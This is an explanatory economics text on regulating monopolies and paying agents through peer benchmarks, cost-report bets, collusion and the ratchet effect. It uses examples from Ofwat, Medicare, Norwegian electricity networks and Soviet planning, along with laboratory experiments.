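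Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed when it is worth paying agents by comparison with their peers. The benefit comes entirely from the information the comparison provides, and Holmstrom concluded that competition in itself is worthless. If the agents' results are independent, a peer's result provides no information about an agent's effort and only adds noise to the agent's pay. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that it is then best to pay risk-averse agents only on their own results.

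Results can also move in opposite directions, as when two factories depend on the same limited supply of parts. A good result at one then suggests the other had bad luck, so good results at both are strong evidence that both worked hard. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) shows that in such cases the principal should reward agents when their peers also do well. It recommends relative pay when results are positively correlated, and treats Shleifer's model as the extreme case of perfect correlation.

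The companies in Shleifer's model face no uncertainty, so the regulator can hold them responsible for every pound of their costs. Armstrong and Sappington note that the same rule would put too much risk on risk-averse companies with unpredictable costs. It is still generally best to let peers' results affect a company's pay, but with a lower sharing rate.

### Comparing reports instead of results

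So far the principal has compared what agents did. It can also compare what they report about their costs. This works even if the agents differ, as long as their costs are correlated, so that one agent's cost helps predict another's.

Suppose two contractors each have a cost of either 100 or 120, and the client pays whatever cost they report because it cannot check. A contractor whose cost is 100 would gain 20 by reporting 120. Whichever cost one contractor has, there is a 75 per cent chance that the other has the same cost.

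The client attaches a bet to the high report. A contractor that reports 120 receives an extra 10 if the other contractor also reports 120, and pays a fine of 30 if the other reports 100. An honest high-cost contractor expects to win 10 three times out of four and lose 30 once, so it breaks even on the bet on average. A low-cost contractor that pads its report expects to win 10 once and lose 30 three times, for an average loss of 20, which cancels its entire gain from padding.

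If the other contractor is honest, honesty is a best response for both types, and neither earns any rent. The client learns the true cost and pays only that. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the client usually has to pay for honesty. Fleckinger and colleagues call such models "provocative and controversial". Armstrong and Sappington trace the idea to Demski and Sappington in 1984 and Crémer and McLean in 1985.

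In theory, even a very weak correlation is enough. Suppose the chance that the two costs match is only 51 per cent. The client then needs a reward of 490 and a fine of 510 to deter a lie worth 20. More generally, if a low-cost contractor gains *G* by padding, and the chance that the other's cost is low is *q* when the contractor's own cost is low and *r* when it is high, the client needs

reward = *Gr*/(*q* − *r*), fine = *G*(1 − *r*)/(*q* − *r*).

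Both grow without limit as *q* and *r* approach each other. A risk-averse contractor would refuse such a bet, and a small contractor could not pay the fine.

The client must also know the probabilities precisely. If a high-cost contractor has a 50 per cent chance of facing a low-cost peer, instead of the 49 per cent the client assumed, it loses 10 on average by reporting honestly and will turn down the job. Shleifer's regulator doesn't need these probabilities, but it has to find companies that are alike. A client that compares reports can use quite different agents, provided it knows exactly how their costs are related.

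The scheme also works only if each contractor expects the other to be honest. If both always report 120, each collects the reward of 10 every time. A low-cost contractor then gains 30, including the padding, and would gain nothing by switching to an honest report. The scheme therefore has a second equilibrium in which low-cost contractors lie, and the contractors could reach it without an explicit agreement. Researchers have designed payment rules that remove such equilibria, but lying is harder to prevent when contractors can make side deals.

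Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, extend the scheme to companies that a regulator deals with repeatedly. Because of the ratchet effect, such a company has more to gain from lying at the start. The regulator can offset this by making the first reward and fine larger. In the example with a 75 per cent chance of a match, five years of padding would be worth 100, so the client would need a first-year reward of 50 and a fine of 150. After the first year, it can simply reimburse costs.

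They suggest that this fits the facts, because regulators commonly reimburse costs and seldom use yardsticks. But those facts are equally consistent with regulators never having used such bets. They also argue that large companies with diversified shareholders can bear the risk, and cite California's attempt to have federal regulators charge electricity companies $9 billion. One of those companies, Enron, was already bankrupt, so the example also shows why a regulator might not be able to collect a large fine.

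### Letting a company fail

Shleifer's rule depends on the regulator's willingness to let a company lose money. In the three-company example, a company that makes no effort while the others cut their costs loses £250. If the regulator covers that loss because the town still needs water, the idle company breaks even, like the companies that spent £250 on improvements. Managers who dislike disruption will then leave things as they are, and if all three companies expect a rescue, the unit cost may stay at £20.

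A regulator may find it hard to refuse, especially as it cannot be sure that the company is to blame. The company on rocky ground lost £200 despite working efficiently, and a badly run company will claim that its ground is rocky too. A company can also make refusing harder. Armstrong and Sappington describe research in which regulated companies borrow heavily so that a low price would bring them closer to bankruptcy, and the regulator sets a higher price to avoid that.

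The regulator must be equally firm about paying successful companies what it promised. Once all three companies have spent £250 and reached a unit cost of £15, the regulator could keep the price at £15 and withhold the transfers. Each company would then lose £250, and a company that foresaw this would not invest. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche cite work by Dalen and by Sobel showing that yardsticks achieve the ideal result in such cases only if the regulator commits itself before the companies invest. Without that commitment, comparison may discourage investment because it gives the regulator better information about how much profit it could take back.

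### When savings come back through other companies

Leaving a company's own cost out of its price is not enough if its actions affect the other companies' costs. Suppose that whenever one of the three companies cuts its unit cost by £1, the other two learn from it and each save 30 pence per unit. Its price then falls by 30 pence, so it keeps only 70 pence of each pound it saves and stops at a cut of £3.50. The efficient cut, counting the benefit to the other two, would be £8. The rule therefore discourages the research and shared improvements that would be most valuable to the industry. Armstrong and Sappington report that if the regulator also cannot commit to limiting its use of comparisons, the public can be worse off than if the regulator had no power to make them.

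Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli (2019), in *On the optimality of the yardstick regulation*, study a version of Shleifer's model in which companies invest continuously and their efficiency wears off unless they keep investing. If the companies start out equal and fix their investment plans at the beginning, the yardstick rule produces the efficient result throughout. If they start with different costs, it does so only in the long run, once their costs have converged.

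The result changes if each company watches the others and adjusts its investment as it goes. When one company becomes more efficient, the other companies' prices fall. The others then sell more, so a further cut in unit cost is worth more to them and they invest more. Their costs fall, which lowers the first company's price. The first company's own cost therefore affects its yardstick, and the rule no longer gives the efficient result. Bisceglia and colleagues suggest that companies might even invest too much, but could not prove it. They still expect the rule to do better than leaving the monopolies unregulated.

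This chain depends on customers buying more when the price falls. If each company sells a fixed 100 units, or each contractor does one job of a set size, a lower price does not make a further saving more valuable, and the others have no reason to react in this way. So a principal paying for separate jobs of known size can worry less about this effect than about whether the jobs are comparable.

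## Peer benchmarks in hospitals, water and power

A hospital admission is close to a separate job of known size, and thousands of US hospitals handle similar ones. In 1983 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, stopped reimbursing hospitals for their reasonable charges and began paying a flat rate for each admission. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) treats this as yardstick competition because the rate is based on what hospitals across the country spend.

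### A fixed payment for each diagnosis

Medicare assigns each patient to a diagnostic group and bases the payment on the average national cost of treating that group. It adjusts the rate for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural. If the rate is $10,000 and the hospital spends $8,000, it keeps $2,000. One hospital's reported costs barely affect the national average, so it gains almost nothing by overstating them. When costs fall across hospitals, the average and later rates fall too, and taxpayers receive the saving.

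The average stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, according to a 1991 review by Feinglass and Holloway that Tangerås cites. The new rates began three years into that period, so some of the fall may have come before them. The review found little direct evidence that care had got worse, and a 1987 study by Carroll and Erwin found no sign that patients were leaving hospital sicker than before. In 2000 the government extended fixed payments to outpatients.

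### Water companies in England and Wales

Ofwat has far fewer companies to compare, and their customers cannot switch. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), from a government-appointed review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, describes how Ofwat sets an allowance every five years for each company's *base* spending, which covers running and maintaining the system. Ofwat uses past data to estimate how costs vary with companies' circumstances, then sets the allowance at the historical upper quartile of efficiency, so a typical company has to cut its costs to meet it. For new projects, known as *enhancement*, Ofwat also considers the companies' own proposals.

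A company can claim extra money for circumstances that the models don't cover. These claims accounted for about 6.5 per cent of base spending in the 2024 review, up from less than 1 per cent in 2019. Ofwat assessed a further 14 per cent outside its main models, up from 10 per cent. It therefore assessed about a fifth of base spending by means other than the standard comparison.

The effect of Ofwat's yardstick on quality is hard to isolate because environmental law, company debt and the amount of inspection have also changed since privatisation in 1989. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) reports that bathing water has improved since privatisation and that companies complied better with a range of environmental criteria between 2011 and 2024. But the nine large companies in England earned only 16 of a possible 36 stars for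 their environmental performance in 2025, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011.

### Electricity networks

The Dutch energy regulator bases the revenue of electricity networks on average costs across the sector. It allows for some regional differences and adjusts revenue according to how a network's power cuts compare with the average. Norway's regulator uses *data envelopment analysis* to look for a combination of other networks that does at least as much work as the one under review for less money.

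| Network | Customers | Kilometres of line | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 200 | £10m |
| B | 10,000 | 400 | £10m |
| C | 15,000 | 300 | £12.5m |
| D | 10,000 | 400 | £12m |

Half of A and half of B would serve 15,000 customers over 300 kilometres of line for £10 million. C does the same work for £12.5 million, so its efficiency score is 80 per cent. D does the same work as B for £2 million more and scores 83 per cent.

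Norway also adjusts for conditions such as forest and snow, and adds to each network's costs an estimate of what power cuts cost its customers. Under the formula it introduced in 2007, a network's revenue was 40 per cent of its own cost plus 60 per cent of the benchmark. A network that permanently cut its annual costs by £1 million would therefore keep about £600,000 a year.

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, report that yardstick competition raised efficiency or lowered prices in several cases and was less successful in others. Their examples include Dutch and Spanish energy networks, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses.

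### Agreeing to keep costs high

Thousands of hospitals could hardly agree to keep the national average cost high, but a dozen water companies might agree to do so in their industry, and if they all avoid cutting costs, none will look inefficient compared with the others.

Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, analyses companies that make a secret agreement before they learn their costs and cannot communicate afterwards. The agreement harms the public only if the companies can commit to paying each other. A joint lie may benefit the pair but leave one company worse off, and that company will not take part without compensation. Side payments provide that compensation, so the two can act like a single company.

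When companies report independently, as in the previous section, closely correlated costs make lies easier to deter. Tangerås finds that if the companies collude, the benefit of the yardstick disappears as their costs approach perfect correlation. The regulator then learns nothing new from the second report.

No court would enforce such an agreement, so it has to survive on self-interest. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, work out when it does. Two companies always have the same cost as each other, and the regulator asks both to report it. Let *R* be what each gains in a round by joining in a claim that a low cost is high. Let *A* be the reward for a company that admits to the low cost when the other does not, and δ the value today of a pound due in the next round. After one honest report, the companies never trust each other again.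 The agreement holds if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *A*, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − *R*/*A*.

A regulator that only fines liars sets *A* at zero, and the agreement then always holds, because companies that stick to it submit matching reports and avoid the fine just as a truthful company would. To prevent this, the regulator has to pay a company for telling the truth when it had agreed to lie.

The reward has an upper limit. In the menu section's example, a job costs 100 or 110 before any special effort, and cutting the cost by *y* takes effort worth *y*²/40. The efficient cut is 20, so the client asks for a final cost of 80 or 90 and pays 10 for the effort. If the job really costs 100 but both contractors claim 110, each has to cut only 10, which takes effort worth 2.5, and gains 7.5. If the job really costs 110, a contractor could claim 100 and cut 30 to reach 80. That takes effort worth 22.5, which is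 12.5 more than the client pays for, so any reward above 12.5 would encourage false claims of low cost.

With a reward of 12.5, the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.4. Only contractors that value a pound in the next round at less than 40 pence would break it, and few businesses are that impatient. If the two possible costs were 20 apart instead of 10, the client could offer as much as 30, but that would raise the threshold only to 0.67.

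Chong and Huet therefore suggest auctioning the right to serve each town periodically. A company that bids honestly while its partner sticks to the agreement wins both towns, and the regulator then has no peer to compare it with until the next auction. If *n* rounds of regulation follow each auction, an agreement to share the towns survives when 2δ(1 − δⁿ) is at most 1. With one or two rounds it always survives, because the gain from winning both towns is too small. With ten, it breaks down if δ is between about 0.50 and 0.92, but more patient companies can still sustain it. Auctions with long contracts therefore help, but may not be enough against companies that expect to be in business for decades.

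### Collusion in the laboratory

In an experiment funded by the Dutch regulator, Dijkstra and colleagues tested four yardsticks on students in Groningen. Each student managed a company with a fixed number of customers and chose a unit cost from 1 to 20. A higher cost reduced profit but brought a private benefit, representing the easier life of a manager who does not economise. That benefit was greatest at a cost of 12, so colluding students did best if everyone chose 12. The students could chat anonymously before each round, played at least 20 rounds with the same partners, and earned an average of €16.22.

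In the first part, 132 students played in pairs in which one company was twice as large as the other.

| Basis of the price | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Rounds in which both chose 12 | Average price in other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other company's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% | 7.12 |
| Simple average of both | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% | 8.59 |
| Average weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% | 9.76 |
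| Lower of the two costs | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% | 7.11 |

The lower-cost rule did worst, although it sounds the toughest. The lower-cost company's own cost sets the price, so that company gains no profit by reducing its cost further. It also has no incentive to betray a colluding partner, because undercutting the partner immediately lowers the price.

Shleifer's rule, which leaves out the company's own cost, gave the lowest average price. A second part with 423 students compared this rule with the weighted average in groups of two and three companies. Prices averaged 9.71 under Shleifer's rule and 10.32 under the weighted average, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Full collusion occurred in 53 per cent of rounds under both rules. The difference came from the remaining rounds, in which prices averaged 7.29 under Shleifer's rule and 8.61 under the weighted average.

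An earlier experiment by Potters and colleagues, *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, found the opposite for two companies of equal size. They suggested that companies try harder to collude when competing honestly leaves them little profit. In the Groningen experiment, pairs of equal size also had slightly higher prices under Shleifer's rule, but the difference was not significant. With three companies, Shleifer's rule was clearly better.

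Free communication and the absence of any penalty made collusion easier than it would be in industry, so the collusion rates are weak evidence of how often real companies collude. But even students who were not fully colluding stayed far above the predicted price of 1. A regulator should not expect a small group of companies to compete as hard as the theory implies.

### Losing a comparator

Under yardstick competition, a merger can raise prices even for customers of suppliers that weren't involved. In an ordinary market, it mainly harms customers who could have bought from either of the merging companies.

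Suppose network B merges with network C. The merged company has 25,000 customers, 700 kilometres of line and costs of £22.5 million. Before the merger, the benchmark for the two was £20 million. Now no remaining network or combination of networks can do the same work for less than £22.5 million, so the merged company scores 100 per cent without having saved anything. D's benchmark also rises, from £10 million to £12 million, because B no longer exists as a separate comparison, so D scores 100 per cent too.

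A merger can bring real savings, but they have to outweigh the loss of information about every other company in the comparison. A merger in England or Wales can also reduce the information available to Scotland's regulator. The Independent Water Commission notes that this regulator checks the costs of Scottish Water, the country's public water company, against those of companies in England and Wales. The CMA can block a merger between larger water companies in England and Wales if it would prejudice Ofwat's ability to make comparisons.

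### Gaming the comparison

A company can also improve its score by changing what it counts, without merging or reducing its costs. Suppose C starts counting some small connecting cables as lines and reports 375 kilometres instead of 300. The cheapest combination of A and B that matches this costs £11.25 million, so C's score rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Under Norway's 2007 formula, C would receive another £750,000 a year.

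Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, used data envelopment analysis on American utilities to simulate gaming tactics that regulators had reported. They found that the tactics could significantly change both measured efficiency and profit. Because these were simulations, they don't show how common the tactics are.

Hospitals have a similar opportunity, because they record the diagnosis that determines the payment. If a hospital records a complication that moves a patient from a $10,000 group to a $13,000 group, it gains $3,000 for the same treatment. Water companies can benefit from how they divide spending between base and enhancement. Replacing a pipe is maintenance, but replacing it with a stronger one may count as an improvement. A company that can charge the work to an improvement scheme will appear to have lower maintenance costs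 than one that cannot.

### Savings that come from neglect

A cost figure does not show whether a company maintains its pipes cheaply or has stopped maintaining them. Suppose three water companies each need £100 million a year, including £25 million for maintenance, and each receives the average of what the other two spend. If one company skips £15 million of maintenance, it still receives £100 million and makes a profit of £15 million. The other two each receive £92.5 million and lose £7.5 million, even though they kept up their maintenance.

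If they respond by skipping the same work, even without agreeing to, each of the three spends and receives £85 million. None of them profits from neglect any more, but a company that resumes proper maintenance loses £15 million a year. The regulator sees costs fall by 15 per cent and may take this for efficiency.

Hospitals have some protection against this, because a flat rate for each patient makes it profitable to attract patients. A hospital that keeps $2,000 from each admission loses that amount whenever someone chooses another hospital. Tangerås points out that this incentive may produce too much quality or too little, depending on how strongly patients respond to quality. Water companies lack the incentive because their customers cannot respond to quality at all.

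The regulator can pay for quality directly. Tangerås (2009), in *Yardstick Competition and Quality*, proposes payments that depend on both the cost gap between two companies and an indicator of quality. In the water example, if skipping the maintenance lowers a quality score by 10 points, a charge of £1.5 million per point removes the gain. But old pipes may take years to fail, so the score might fall by only 2 points before the next review. The charge would then have to be £7.5 million per point, and a dry summer or a hard frost that lowered the score could cost a careful company millions of pounds.

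Ofwat has rewarded and penalised companies for measured performance since 2014. In the first four years of the 2019 price control, these incentives wiped out the allowed return to shareholders at four companies. Investors told the Independent Water Commission that the results had become too hard to predict, although a badly run company may deserve a large loss.

### The 2025 review and its aftermath

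The Commission concluded that Ofwat relied too heavily on statistical comparison and paid too little attention to each company's circumstances. Companies described a "doom loop", in which a poor performer receives the allowance of a better one, cannot afford to catch up, and falls further behind. They also said that allowances based on past spending carry forward past neglect. Ofwat began to address this in 2024 by adding forecasts to its assessment of maintenance.

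Much of this evidence came from companies and investors that would gain from larger allowances, but some of the history supports them. In 2008 Ofwat had the whole industry revalue its assets, expecting the annual charge for wear to fall. The results implied a significant increase, which would have raised bills. Ofwat adjusted the charge for some companies but rejected a general increase because it found the evidence unconvincing, and it has not repeated the exercise.

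Thames Water's last plan shows how hard it is for a regulator to tell real need from an inflated request. The company had the worst asset health on Ofwat's measures and asked for more money for maintenance. Ofwat found the evidence insufficient, rated the plan inadequate and imposed a penalty of £141 million, which Thames could later earn back. The Commission worried that such penalties deter companies from revealing what they need to spend. Without penalties, however, any company could claim a maintenance backlog to justify a higher request.

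The Commission's alternative is *supervision*. A team assigned to each company would get to know its finances, management and assets, and intervene early if something was going wrong. In setting allowances, the regulator would give "broadly equal weight" to the team's evidence and the statistical models. Companies would have a legal duty to be open with the regulator. The regulator would publish its approach so that all the teams worked consistently.

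The Commission also wanted to keep industry-wide comparison, because customers need an objective check on monopolies. Comparison also keeps out padding, whereas giving the supervisors' view half the weight lets in half of any padding they accept. Supervisors can inspect pipes directly, which a statistical model cannot do, but they get much of their information about them from the company.

The government accepted many of the recommendations in January 2026, when Defra, the environment department, published its white paper *A New Vision for Water* (2026). It plans to replace Ofwat and parts of other agencies with a single regulator. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the white paper as saying that the present system "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling", and notes that each company would have its own supervisory team. Anglian Water supports the idea but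 says the government still has to decide what role supervisors will play in price reviews and how their work will fit with comparative benchmarking.

In November 2026 the EFRA Committee gave the new regulator tentative support. Its members were particularly concerned about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and called for strict recruitment rules, audits and fully transparent decisions.

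The change needs legislation, which the government had promised for 2026. No bill had appeared by 2 December, according to a statement by the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). A week earlier, the Cabinet Office had delayed the bill to 2027 in *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026).

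## How past results become future targets

Ofwat bases each company's allowance on the whole industry's past costs. A principal with only one agent can use only that agent's record, so a rule that induces honest reporting in a single year can fail when it is applied over two years.

In the earlier example of the Soviet bonus rule, a factory lost 20 on average by naming a target of 80 instead of 100. Now suppose that for every unit the factory takes off this year's target, the planners lower next year's tentative target by half a unit and leave the tentative bonus unchanged. Naming 80 then lowers next year's tentative target by 10. At a rate of 10 per unit, that is worth 100 to the factory next year, compared with the 20 it loses this year.

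### How much of the reward survives

Weitzman took up this problem in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). In the simplest form of the model, a manager earns *b* for each unit by which output *y* exceeds a target *q*. The next target then moves part of the way from the old target towards the result:

next target = *q* + λ(*y* − *q*).

If λ is zero, the target never moves. If λ is one, this year's output becomes next year's target. One extra unit earns *b* now, but it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and the manager loses *b* for each unit added to a target. If the manager discounts future income at a rate of *r* a year, these losses are worth *b*λ/(*r* + λ) today. That leaves

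effective reward = *br*/(*r* + λ).

Suppose the bonus is 10 per unit, λ is one half and the discount rate is 10 per cent. An extra unit earns 10 this year, then costs 5 next year, 2.5 the year after, 1.25 the year after that, and so on. Discounted, these losses come to 8.33, so the effective reward is 1.67, and the manager works harder only until one more unit takes effort worth that much. A manager who cared as much about the future as the present would gain nothing, because the undiscounted losses add up to 10.

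| Part of the gap that enters the next target (λ) | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 7.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 2.00 |

Even a weak ratchet effect greatly reduces effort if the manager is patient. A manager who expects to move to another factory soon will give little weight to the current factory's future targets, and so may work harder than one who plans to stay.

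The ratchet weakens the incentive to pad in the same proportion as the incentive for effort. If the target never moves, persuading the planners to start it one unit lower earns 10 every year, which is worth 110 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If λ is one half, later targets catch up and the gain is worth only 18.3, one-sixth as much. The reward for effort also falls to one-sixth, so in this model a ratchet works like a lower sharing rate.

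The planners could restore the incentive to work by raising the bonus from 10 to 60. But padding the opening target would again be worth 110, and every chance rise or fall in output would change the manager's bonus by six times as much. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) identifies a similar problem in a model where both sides are still learning how hard the job is. An agent that slacks off makes the job look harder than it is. To prevent this, the principal has to offer stronger incentives and then pay the agent for bearing the extra risk they create.

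### Why able factories hide

In Weitzman's model, the manager knows in advance how the target will change. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead study a planner that makes no promises and chooses the best terms each year given what it has learned.

Suppose a planner pays a factory 10 for each unit above a quota. Making *y* units takes effort worth *y*²/16 if the factory is weak and *y*²/20 if it is able. At this rate, a weak factory does best to make 80 units and an able one 100. The planner does not know which kind it faces and wants the factory to operate either way, so it sets a quota of 40, at which a weak factory breaks even. If the planner knew the factory was able, it would set a quota of 50 and take the whole profit. For simplicity, the rate stays at 10 in the second year.

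| Able factory's output this year | Profit this year | Quota next year | Profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 180 |

The able factory therefore makes 80 units and passes for a weak one. The planner will leave a weak factory no profit next year whatever it does now, so it produces the amount that is best for it this year.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a higher rate in the first year, because an able factory then gives up more by holding back. In the example, hiding costs the factory one-fifth of the square of the rate, so the planner would have to pay 22.4 per unit instead of 10 to raise that cost to 100. Even a weak factory would then make 179 units, and the last unit would take effort worth more than twice the normal rate. A rate of 10 would be enough only if the factory valued next year's profit at most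 a fifth as much as this year's.

Freixas and colleagues prove that if hiding costs more at higher rates, the best first-year rate is at least as high as the best rate for a single year. At some rates, an able factory hides only some of the time, which leaves the planner partly informed. The planner may even do best to set first-year terms so harsh that weak factories stop production, because an able factory would then have to shut down to pass for a weak one.

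Hiding is especially attractive to a factory that is only slightly better than the one it imitates, because it has to hold back very little. If the weak factory in the example were only half as productive as the able one, a first-year rate of 14.1 would be enough to reveal the difference. Laffont and Tirole emphasize hiding much more in their 1988 paper, where ability varies continuously and every firm has near neighbours to imitate.

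The planner could instead offer an extra 80 to any factory that makes 100 units this year, which would compensate an able factory for revealing itself. But a weak factory could also make 100 units at a loss of 25, collect the 80, and refuse next year's tougher terms. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, following Laffont and Tirole, call this "take the money and run". If the planner leaves the weak factory's terms unchanged, it has to demand at least 120 units for the offer to attract only able factories. The last 20 of those units take effort worth more than 10 each.

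### The old Soviet scheme and the new one

Under the old Soviet scheme, planners set the target themselves and penalized each unit of shortfall more than they rewarded each unit of surplus. Freixas and colleagues compare this with the new scheme, the 1971 rule, for a planner facing two kinds of factory. In a single year, the best old scheme does as well as the best new one, and both do better than any single straight-line bonus. With more than two kinds of factory, the old and new schemes no longer tie.

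Over two years, factories may hide their ability under either scheme, and Freixas and colleagues leave open whether hiding pays less under the new one. The advantage they find in the new scheme is that the truth is the factory's only best announcement, whereas under the old scheme a false announcement could pay just as well. An early, truthful announcement lets planners look for another supplier if output will be low, but it doesn't stop them from raising the target later.

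Grigoriadis, in lecture slides on the Soviet rule, attributes the failure of counterplanning to this ratchet. That is plausible, but the changing rates and weak rewards described earlier could also explain why enterprises stopped offering higher targets.

### When managers do not hold back

A ratchet does not always reduce output. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton analysed the older Soviet bonus and found that managers typically, but not always, produce below capacity. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) modelled a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They showed that underproduction occurs only under certain conditions.

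A demanding target can produce more effort than a slack one, even though the manager faces the same ratchet, partly because of the fixed bonus. Suppose a manager receives 500 for reaching the target and 10 for each unit above it, and the factory can make 100 units. If the target is 100, the manager loses the whole 500 by making 99, which is far more than a slightly lower target next year would be worth. If the target is 90, the manager can cut output to 90, giving up only 100, and avoid a higher target that might be out of reach in a bad year.

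Bain and colleagues also show that planners can use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing. For example, if a factory's capacity rises by 5 units a year and its manager always holds back 10 units, output also rises by 5 a year. Planners who treat output as capacity would underestimate capacity by 10 units each year but still measure its growth correctly.

### Ratchets in the laboratory

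Experiments have tested whether people anticipate this trap. An early one by Chaudhuri found little ratcheting. Most agents revealed their ability in the first period, and principals often failed to use that information to their advantage.

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran a simpler game in China with students and with managers who had faced real planners. The agent chose an output, and the planner then chose the payment schedule for the next period. Some sessions described the players as planners and managers, while others used neutral terms. Some sessions paid five times as much as the standard ones.

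In every version, players moved only gradually towards the outcome in which able firms hide their ability, and never fully reached it. Higher pay made players significantly more strategic at the start. The realistic description made managers more strategic but had little effect on students, so experience of real planning helped mainly when the game resembled it.

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008) tested a still simpler version with 159 people in France. A firm rented a food stall to a worker, first for one week and then for two. One worker in three was able, and computers played the others. In the first week the rent was always low, and an able worker earned 35 by producing a lot or 22.5 by producing little. The firm saw the output and then chose a low or high rent for the next two weeks, when an able worker could earn 70 or 34.

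When the game had one stage, able workers in the group without competition chose low output 4 per cent of the time. With two stages, they did so in 171 of 277 cases, or 62 per cent. The share rose from 48 per cent in the first five rounds to between 63 and 68 per cent in later rounds. Four of the 14 able workers never chose low output.

Firms charged the high rent 92 per cent of the time after high output, but only 12 per cent after low output. At those frequencies, an able worker could expect to earn about 88 in total by hiding their ability, compared with 72 by producing a lot from the start.

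Competition almost eliminated the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, able workers chose high output in the first week in all 180 cases. In 174 cases at least one firm then offered the low rent, so a worker whose original firm asked for a high rent could usually rent from the other. When two workers competed for each firm, able workers hid their ability in only 12 per cent of cases, because a good result helped them keep the stall. But firms then charged the high rent 94 per cent of the time after high output, and so kept most of the gain.

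A gas network or a Soviet factory cannot move to another regulator or planner, so the version without competition fits those cases better. Managers in ordinary companies have more options. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good results, but the managers who had done well found their next targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. A rising target therefore does not by itself show that good performance is being punished, since the manager may expect to do even better next year.

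*Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (2012) also found that companies adjust targets differently after good and bad results. Successful companies often lowered earnings targets after executives missed them but rarely raised them otherwise, so their executives could have a good year with little risk of a higher target the next. Poorly performing companies did the reverse, often raising targets after executives met them but rarely lowering them after a miss.

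### Promises that last longer

A principal can weaken the ratchet by fixing the contract's terms for several years. Suppose a regulator resets a company's baseline to its actual cost every five years, and the sharing rate is 50 per cent. A company that finds a permanent saving of £1 million a year in the first year keeps £2.5 million before the reset. If it finds the saving in the fifth year, it keeps only £0.5 million. It would do better to delay the saving by a year, start the new period with a higher baseline, and keep £2.5 million.

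At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the company receives about 19 per cent of the value of a permanent saving made in the first year and less than 5 per cent of the value of one made in the fifth. Both shares are well below the stated rate of 50 per cent.

Under *rolling retention*, the company has no reason to delay a saving, because it keeps its share for five years after making it, even if the baseline changes. In the example, the saving is worth £2.5 million to the company in whichever year it begins. The regulator must treat cost increases in the same way. Otherwise the company could let its costs rise by £1 million for a year, bear £0.5 million of that, and then collect £2.5 million for bringing them back down.

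Rolling retention also requires the regulator to keep paying for old savings after the next review, when it may have new managers and face complaints about high profits. Freixas and colleagues give similar reasons why planners rarely commit themselves. A planner can change the scheme at will, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Writing terms for many factories years ahead is costly, and the planner may later learn information it wants to use. Yet in their model, a planner that could commit would never do worse than one that couldn't, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway.

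A law or binding contract can stop the principal from changing the terms unilaterally, but it is harder to stop both sides from agreeing to change them. In the menu example, the high-cost contractor chose the cost-sharing contract, under which the client paid 102.5 and the contractor broke even.

Suppose the same contract covers the same job next year. The client now knows that the contractor has high costs, so it no longer needs a weak incentive to limit a low-cost contractor's rent. It offers a fixed price of 101 instead. The contractor cuts its spending to 90, with effort worth 10, and makes a profit of 1, while the client saves 1.5. Both gain, so neither will ask a court to enforce the original terms.

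But a low-cost contractor that expects this renegotiation has more reason to pretend its costs are high. With a fixed price of 101, it would spend 80 and earn 11 in the second year instead of 5. The client must therefore pay it more in the first year to choose the fixed-price contract honestly. A binding contract helps less than it appears to, unless the client can also refuse a change that would benefit both sides.

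### What peers change

If a principal sets an agent's baseline from other agents' results, it does not have to promise to ignore what it learns about that agent. Suppose planners set each factory's target to the previous year's average output at 14 similar factories, including the factory itself. With a bonus of 10 per unit above target and a discount rate of 10 per cent, a factory's effective reward for an extra unit is 9.35. If the target were the factory's own previous output, the reward would be 0.91. If the planners leave out the factory's own result, as in Shleifer's rule, the reward is 10.

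The ratchet returns if the planners adjust the average for each factory's past performance. A factory that usually makes 10 units more than its peers would then get a target 10 units higher, so it would again gain by holding back.

IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a five-year study by Aranda, Arellano and Dávila of target setting at a large travel company. They concluded that supervisors do better to use comparable peers' results than to rely on each person's past results alone, because using peer results helps avoid the ratchet effect.

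Comparing reports can also replace commitment. In Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's scheme, first-year rewards and fines cancel the whole gain from lying, so the regulator can use everything it learns.

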